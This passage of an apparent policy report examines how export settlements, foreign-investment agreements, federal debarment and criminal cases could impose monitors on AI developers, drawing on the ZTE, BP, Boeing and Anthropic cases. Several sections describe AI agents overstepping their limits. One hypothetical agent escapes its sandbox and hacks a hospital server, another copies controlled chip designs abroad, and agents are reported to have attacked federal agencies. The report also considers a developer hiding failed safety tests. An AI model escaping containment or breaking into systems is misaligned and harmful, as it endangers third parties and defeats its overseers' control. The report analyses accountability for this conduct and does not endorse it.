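ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for a status report on those employees, and a month later ZTE admitted that its statements were false. It had paid bonuses to employees responsible for the violations, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). BIS activated the denial order on April 15.

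The order stopped American companies from selling ZTE even common electronic parts and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley explained in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Within weeks ZTE announced that its major operations had ceased. President Trump then said he was working with China's president to get the company back into business. He did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). BIS's leverage therefore depends partly on whether the White House lets it keep a ban in place.

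ZTE signed a new settlement in June. It paid $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow at an American bank, and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. If ZTE breaks the agreement, BIS can take the escrow money and impose a ten-year denial order. ZTE waived its right to appeal that decision.

### ZTE's compliance coordinator

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Superseding Settlement Agreement* with ZTE calls the overseer a special compliance coordinator. BIS selects the coordinator, and ZTE pays for the coordinator and a staff of at least six. In August 2018 the Department of Commerce (2018) named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, to the post.

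ZTE had no right to nominate candidates. Only BIS can remove the coordinator, and ZTE may not hire the coordinator or the staff for five years after the order ends.

The coordinator has access to all staff, records, systems and facilities related to export compliance. ZTE agreed not to claim legal privilege over this material, although under the same paragraph nothing in the agreement requires ZTE to waive privilege. Meta's auditor, by contrast, cannot see privileged documents.

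If ZTE thinks a request is too burdensome, it must first raise the objection with the coordinator. BIS settles any dispute that remains, and its decision is final. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI's own executives and directors would make the final decision in a similar dispute.

The coordinator reported to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board every quarter in the first year, and must report at least twice a year after that. The coordinator took over the annual audits after a separate, court-appointed monitor finished. ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify compliance with each audit under penalty of perjury.

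### The court-appointed monitor

Under its 2017 guilty plea, ZTE already had a monitor, James Stanton, who answered to Ed Kinkeade, a federal judge in Dallas. According to *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022), the company lied to both the monitor and the government about disciplining its employees. Kinkeade responded in October 2018 by extending ZTE's probation and the monitor's term from three years to five.

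Cooperation improved for a while but declined again around March 2021, when a grand jury indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. The monitor told the court that ZTE had not introduced compliance programs at all its subsidiaries, had not corrected improper exports, and relied on flawed or untested compliance software. The Justice Department said it was not in a position to prove violations on these points and suggested that Commerce's coordinator review them.

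Kinkeade held ZTE legally responsible for the laboratory director's part in the visa scheme, but he let the probation end on March 22, 2022. The probation had reached the legal maximum of five years, and ZTE had already paid the maximum fine. Data Center Dynamics noted that the Commerce Department's monitor would stay for another six years. That monitor was in a stronger position than Stanton because BIS understands export law and can act on the findings itself.

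The public learned little from either overseer. The court kept most of the criminal case under seal, and in June 2022 Dow Jones and Reuters asked it to release the records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. ZTE Corporation*.

### Audits at Seagate and Cadence

BIS has asked for much less from companies that had not already broken a settlement. In April 2023 it fined the American hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licenses. Seagate also accepted a five-year suspended denial order and admitted the conduct, as Thompson Hine (2023) reported. It agreed to three audits of its compliance with the rule it had broken, two by its own staff and the third by an outside consultant it chose.

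Cadence, which sells chip-design software, settled in July 2025. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to organizations developing supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programs. BIS counted 61 violations, and Cadence agreed to pay BIS and the Justice Department more than $140 million combined, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

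Cadence must complete two internal audits of its worldwide export compliance program and send the results to BIS. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that BIS can refuse or withdraw Cadence's export licenses if the company breaks the settlement. But the Justice Department did not require an outside monitor, which DLA Piper (2025) saw as a sign of greater restraint across the department.

An AI developer's first export settlement would probably resemble Cadence's. ZTE had to accept a coordinator only after it had lied about complying with its first agreement and the ban had left it with almost no bargaining power.

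### Recent chip cases

In a 2026 settlement, the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei, according to *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026). Bosch had cooperated with the government and became the first company to avoid criminal charges under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

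The government's AI chip cases have focused on alleged smugglers. In a November statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations, involving chips worth billions of dollars. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (Department of Justice, 2026) describes one recent case. A monitor would make little sense at a business that exists mainly to smuggle chips, because the government would rather close it than reform it.

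The same statement described a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The departments did not accuse Nvidia of anything. If they found that a large chip supplier or AI developer had ignored obvious signs of smuggling, an independent monitor would be a more realistic remedy, since the company would stay in business.

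### What could expose an AI developer

**Chips.** A developer that builds data centers abroad has to export chips to them or rely on a partner that does. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have needed a license because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. American companies are exempt if someone files the required reports. A developer that built a data center in Malaysia would want to make sure its supplier had filed them.

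**Computing power for Chinese companies.** The same rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center, wherever it is, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance." About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting work between them.

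Before its interim final rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion. Data centers already serving customers covered by the rule have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers.

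The rule mostly affects companies that rent out chips, but it could reach an AI developer with its own data centers. If a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company made very heavy use of a developer's model, BIS might argue that the subsidiary was getting indirect access to the chips running the model. The developer could reply that it sells answers, not computing power. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online stores and social media companies use, but has no similar exemption for chatbots.

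**Foreign staff.** Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The rules exempt permanent residents and published research, so ordinary machine learning work seldom causes a problem. A developer that tests models for hacking ability should be more careful, because the rules cover some technology for building intrusion tools. BIS does allow a lot of defensive work without a license.

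**Model weights.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no longer has an export control specific to model weights. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a license requirement for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights. General export restrictions probably still apply to unpublished weights, so a developer could not, for example, sell a copy to a buyer under a denial order.

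A denial order would hurt an American developer less than it hurt ZTE. The developer could still buy chips in the United States, and foreign customers could probably keep using models that run on American servers, because BIS has generally not treated such access as an export. But the developer could not equip data centers abroad or send controlled technology to its foreign offices. BIS might also hesitate to damage a company that the administration considers important to competing with China.

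### Outside checks as a license condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require an outside check before an export even when the exporter has not violated any rules. Under a January 2026 policy, an independent tester in the United States must confirm that certain chips are no more powerful than the license allows before an exporter can send them to China (BIS, 2026).

BIS could use the same approach with data centers, since it will consider license applications under the November rule case by case. It might grant an operator a license on condition that an outside auditor regularly checks the operator's customer records. The auditor would have a reason to ask who was using the chips and how much computing power they received. The size of any model a customer was training might matter to the license, but the model's behavior in safety tests probably would not.

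### Foreign investment agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury secretary chairs, examines whether foreign investments threaten national security. If an investment creates a risk that the parties can reduce, the Committee may approve it on conditions, usually set out in a written agreement. Because the President can block an investment or order the investor to sell, companies have a strong reason to accept conditions even if they have done nothing wrong.

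The Committee can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review a smaller stake in a company that works on critical technology, operates critical infrastructure or holds sensitive data on Americans, if the investor gets at least one of the following:

- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, or the right to send an observer
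- a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

An AI developer could qualify if its chatbot collects health and financial information from millions of identifiable users. It may also qualify if it designs its own advanced chips, because critical technology includes many items under export control. Model weights alone are less likely to count as critical technology now that BIS has removed their export control category.

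Whether the Committee can review an investment also depends on its terms. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round. The Committee would generally have no power over a small stake like this if the investor received only shares and ordinary financial reports. It could review the deal if the investor could also send an observer to board meetings where directors discussed unreleased models. It might then require the developer to keep the observer out of technical discussions and the investor's staff out of its research systems. A monitor could check compliance using attendance records and access logs.

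The company usually proposes and pays the monitor, and the government approves the choice. The law requires the Committee to ensure that an outside monitor owes no fiduciary duty to the parties, meaning no duty to put their interests first. The monitor reports to the government in confidence. If the company breaks the agreement, the Committee can fine it $5 million or the value of the transaction, and sometimes more. In 2024 the Committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for violating obligations it had accepted when it merged with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly.

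TikTok negotiated the most ambitious agreement of this kind, but it never took full effect. The 2022 draft provided for independent monitors and auditors, and for the American software company Oracle to inspect the app's source code. The government rejected it, partly because officials did not trust TikTok's Chinese owner and doubted that they could detect violations. In the later court case, the government said the code had about two billion lines and would take Oracle three years to review. A monitor at an AI developer would have a similar problem if the agreement required proof that a model contained no hidden behavior, though checking who had downloaded the model would be far easier.

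Current policy also discourages long monitorships. In February 2025 President Trump told the Committee to stop using open-ended agreements and to prefer specific steps that companies can finish by a deadline. A developer might therefore have to move its weights to a more secure system within six months, with one audit at the end, instead of accepting a monitor for years.

### Access to safety work

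| Question | ZTE's coordinator | Seagate's and Cadence's audits | Foreign investment monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | A breach of ZTE's first settlement | Settlements over illegal exports | An investment that creates a security risk, with no violation needed |
| Who appoints the overseer | BIS | The company | Usually the company, with government approval |
| Who pays | ZTE | The company | Usually the company |
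| What the overseer may see | Everything related to export compliance | The company's compliance with export rules | Whatever the agreement covers |
| What the overseer can compel | Cooperation, with BIS deciding disputes | No changes directly, but BIS can act on the results | Usually information, with the government penalizing a breach |
| Who reads the reports | BIS and ZTE's chief executive and board | The company and BIS | The government and usually the company, in confidence |
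| How long it lasts | Ten years, until 2028 | Three audits at Seagate, two at Cadence | Until the agreement ends or the government releases the company |

A coordinator like ZTE's could examine an AI developer's containment only where it affected exports. If an escaped agent copied controlled chip designs to a server in another country, the developer might have made an illegal export, and the coordinator could ask why the sandbox had failed. If the agent broke into an American company's network but sent no controlled technology abroad, the coordinator would have no clear reason to investigate.

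A foreign investment monitor could look more closely at a model's security, because a foreign investor might try to steal the model. But the Committee can impose conditions only for risks that arise from the investment. A developer's poor testing for biological weapons risks would usually predate the investment and be unrelated to it. The Committee would have a better argument for imposing conditions if the investor gained influence over safety decisions. It could then bar the investor's director from voting on whether to release a model. The monitor could check who had voted, but not whether the model was safe to release.

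## Federal contracts and criminal charges

The federal government can refuse to buy from a company it doesn't trust. In 2014 the oil company BP accepted an independent auditor for five years so that it could compete for federal contracts and leases again. Several leading AI developers sell to federal agencies and could face the same choice. A criminal case can also end with a monitor, but prosecutors first need a crime they can prove, and proving one is difficult when an AI agent breaks into a computer nobody told it to attack.

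### How agencies exclude a contractor

The rules on exclusion are in *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Mondaq's *A Long Overdue Update Suspension and Debarment Under the FAR Today* describes two checks. Before each award, a contracting officer decides whether the company is fit to receive it, based partly on its record of integrity. A different official can ask at any time whether the company is "presently responsible," meaning whether the government can trust it now. Exclusion is meant to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that has dismissed the managers behind a fraud and repaired its controls may avoid it.

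Suspension is temporary, usually while an investigation or court case continues, and an indictment is enough to justify it. Debarment generally lasts up to three years. It requires a conviction, a civil judgment or proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred. The causes include:

- fraud, bribery, false statements and other offenses that show a lack of business integrity
- serious or repeated failures to perform government contracts
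- a knowing failure by senior managers to report certain crimes connected with a federal contract
- any other cause serious enough to affect the company's present responsibility

A company has 30 days to answer a notice of proposed debarment, but it generally can't win new contracts in the meantime. One agency's decision applies across the executive branch. Existing contracts can continue, and an agency head can allow a new one for a compelling reason.

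The official can also decide against exclusion. Relevant factors include the company's internal controls, whether it reported the problem itself, and whether it has signed an earlier agreement over similar conduct, according to Maynard Nexsen's *FAR Council Publishes Final Rule to Update Suspension and Debarment Procedures*. In an administrative agreement, the company promises reforms, often with an outside monitor or auditor, and the agency lets it keep competing for federal work. Agencies must publish these agreements even if the company signed before formal proceedings began, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Long Awaited Final Rule*.

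The Trump administration began rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025. The *FAR Overhaul* text drops a section that let agencies set special standards of responsibility for particular purchases. But the official regulation effective March 13, 2026, still contains the rules on suspension and debarment.

### BP's agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency

The 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On November 15, 2012, prosecutors filed criminal charges against a BP subsidiary, along with its agreement to plead guilty. Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP. The suspension covered 25 BP entities, according to *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (Snow, 2014).

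PBS's *Ban lifted BP can resume work* reported that for 16 months BP could not lease more offshore oil and gas properties or renew its fuel contracts with the US military. BP sued, and the EPA proposed debarment. BP dropped its lawsuit when the two settled in March 2014, shortly before the government offered more than 40 million acres of the Gulf for exploration.

The EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) lists the BP convictions that led to the case, which included 11 counts of manslaughter, obstruction of Congress, and older environmental crimes in Alaska and Texas. BP agreed to train staff in ethics, protect employees who raised concerns, check the safety management of its drilling contractors, and keep executives' pay tied to safety.

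BP's American arm had to propose at least two auditors. The EPA could reject them all, and BP chose from those the EPA accepted. Federal ethics rules prevented EPA staff from suggesting a name, so the government could not nominate the candidates, which is Neil Getnick's preferred solution.

The two sides expected the auditor to complete most annual reviews using BP's own reports and certifications and the work of two monitors from the criminal case. If these weren't enough, the auditor could ask for more records. The auditor could also interview employees without their managers present, though employees could decline.

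The ethics monitor had more power than the auditor. If BP disputed one of the monitor's recommendations under the agreement and 45 days of talks failed, the EPA decided whether BP had to adopt it.

| Question | BP's independent auditor | BP's ethics monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | The agreement that ended BP's suspension | A subsidiary's guilty plea, with extra duties under the agreement |
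| Who appoints the overseer | BP, from candidates the EPA accepts | The Justice Department |
| Who pays | BP | Presumably BP |
| What the overseer may see | BP's reports first, then records and staff if needed, except privileged material | Ethics programs, past staff surveys and employees willing to talk |
| What the overseer can compel | A plan to correct any deficiency | Adoption of recommendations, with the EPA settling disputes under the agreement |
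| Who reads the reports | The EPA, BP and the ethics monitor; the public on request, minus confidential material | The EPA, BP and the auditor |
| How long it lasts | Five years | Until about the end of the agreement |

The other monitor from the criminal case, for process safety, is the more useful model for AI. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks in industrial operations. This monitor reviewed BP's deepwater drilling in the Gulf. If BP failed to adopt the monitor's final recommendations, or to fund and staff them, that would be a material breach of the EPA agreement, and the EPA could exclude BP again. A similar expert at an AI developer could review how the company isolates experimental models, and the developer would risk its federal contracts if it ignored the advice.

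The agreement expired in March 2019. In internal notes from that February, BP America recorded that it had completed more than 3,250 milestones. The accounting firm Grant Thornton had found no deficiencies in the final audit and made four observations. BP therefore seems to have kept its promises, but many of them concerned training, certifications and reports, and completing these doesn't prove that drilling became safer. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen had objected in 2014, Snow reported, that an auditor was not enough protection for taxpayers because BP had not shown that its culture had changed.

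### A technology company's 18-day suspension

On October 1, 2010, the Small Business Administration suspended GTSI, a Virginia company that sold computers and software to federal agencies. The agency alleged that GTSI had used small companies as fronts to get work reserved for small businesses. GTSI signed an administrative agreement on October 19. Its chief executive and top lawyer resigned, and the company accepted a monitor approved by the agency during a three-year term.

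GTSI gave in within three weeks, while BP held out for 16 months. BP could keep selling fuel to the public during its suspension, but GTSI had few customers outside government.

### What could lead an agency to exclude an AI developer

The clearest case would be a developer lying to an agency. If a developer falsely told the Department of Energy that it had tested a model for leaks of sensitive data, the department could propose debarment without waiting for a criminal conviction.

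An escaped agent would be a harder case. The official would probably have to rely on the general category of serious causes and argue that a company unable to control its own models is not a responsible supplier. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that, at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley cited recent attacks on the Commerce and Education Departments and the SEC. An agency would have good reason to doubt a supplier whose agents had broken into the agency's systems. The developer would answer that it had since improved its safeguards. Because the question is whether the company is responsible now, the two sides might reach an agreement for an auditor to check the improvements.

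Such an auditor could look well beyond the developer's government work. The EPA's agreement covered BP's drilling and ethics programs, even though some of the contracts at stake were for military fuel. An agreement with an AI developer could likewise cover experiments on models that no agency had bought. Few other routes to a monitor allow as much freedom in setting the scope of its work.

Excluding a supplier from federal contracts also hurts an agency that depends on that supplier. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that worked on rocket launches because Boeing had obtained a competitor's confidential documents. The suspension lasted 20 months, and the Air Force made exceptions when it needed Boeing's rockets. An agency that had built its software around one company's model would have a similar problem, particularly if the alternatives were worse. The developer would know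 this and could hold out for a weaker agreement.

The threat is also weaker against a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, much less than it raised in its share offering. Losing federal work could still worry banks and other customers that take the government's judgment seriously.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Defense Department excluded Anthropic in 2026 by designating it a supply-chain risk rather than debarring it. The designation also restricted defense contractors' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in their Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) traces the designation to failed negotiations over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous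 weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

The department used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The court found "ample support" for the department's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

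A supply-chain designation, unlike debarment, is meant to address the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a system the government relies on. The department doesn't have to show that the supplier committed fraud or broke a contract, and the supplier may not benefit from reforming its ethics program. The exclusion can also be narrower than a debarment, which normally applies to every federal agency. The designation of Anthropic concerned Pentagon work.

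A supplier might still be able to propose a monitor, because the department must conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available before it uses these powers. A supplier accused of weak security, for example, could offer to let an outside expert inspect its software updates and argue that this would reduce the risk enough. Such an offer would not have resolved Anthropic's dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which uses to allow, not about whether Anthropic was keeping a promise.

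The case also shows that the government can use its buying power against a developer's safety limits. Developers that saw Anthropic lose military work might hesitate to put similar restrictions in their own contracts.

### Intent when an AI agent breaks in

In a criminal case, a company can accept a monitor through a deferred prosecution agreement, or a judge can impose one as a condition of probation after a conviction, as happened to ZTE. Either way, prosecutors need a charge they could prove in court. A company is generally criminally liable when an employee breaks the law on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

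At the September hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's summer incidents. He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why prosecutors can't just make that substitution. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorization. Justice Department policy says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Software has no criminal intent of its own, so prosecutors would have to show that a person knew those facts.

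Consider three versions of an attack during a test:

1. An engineer starts the test believing that the agent has no internet access. The agent escapes overnight and breaks into a hospital's server. The engineer may have been careless but did not intend the break-in.
2. The same thing happens after four earlier escapes, and a manager has rejected a request for better isolation. The manager knew that an attack was possible, but not that this agent would attack this hospital.
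3. The engineer sees the agent inside the hospital's server and lets it continue because the results are interesting. From then on, prosecutors have a person who knew about the access and chose to allow it.

The third version would be by far the easiest to prosecute. Lawyers disagree about the second. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its models might do this. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today."

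Bailey's view seems closer to the current law. Parts of the act punish reckless damage, but only after an intentional break-in. Kajunju's argument would be stronger if managers had deliberately avoided learning the truth, for example by switching off a log because they expected it to show an attack. Courts can treat this willful blindness as knowledge.

The manslaughter law used against BP covers deaths caused by negligence on ships, and BP's pollution offense was also based on negligence. Prosecutors could therefore obtain a process safety monitor after the rig explosion without proving that anyone intended it. The federal hacking law has no equivalent offense for a company that negligently lets an AI agent loose.

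A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. That standard would cover the second version of the hospital attack and perhaps the first. Prosecutors could then offer a deferred prosecution agreement that included a monitor for the developer's test environments. But Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), and the bill had apparently not passed by early December.

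The known government investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic are civil, and no federal criminal inquiry into the agents' attacks is publicly known. The FBI had announced none by September 24, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Hawley that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic unless new evidence appeared. Attorney General Todd Blanche described a broader scope, saying that the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law."

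### Lying to the government about a model

Prosecutors would have an easier case if employees lied about an incident or a safety test. In 2021 they charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its pilots had deceived federal officials about flight-control software on the 737 Max. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, but prosecutors only had to prove the deception, and they had the pilots' messages as evidence.

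An AI developer could commit a similar crime by hiding a failed test from federal evaluators. It is a crime to knowingly make an important false statement to a federal agency, even if the company volunteered the information. Messages between the researchers who ran the test and the staff who wrote to the agency could show who knew the statement was false.

Even a strong case may not produce a monitor. Boeing's 2021 deferred prosecution agreement did not include one. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. A federal judge rejected that deal, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor. In 2025 the department accepted a compliance consultant instead and dropped the charge.
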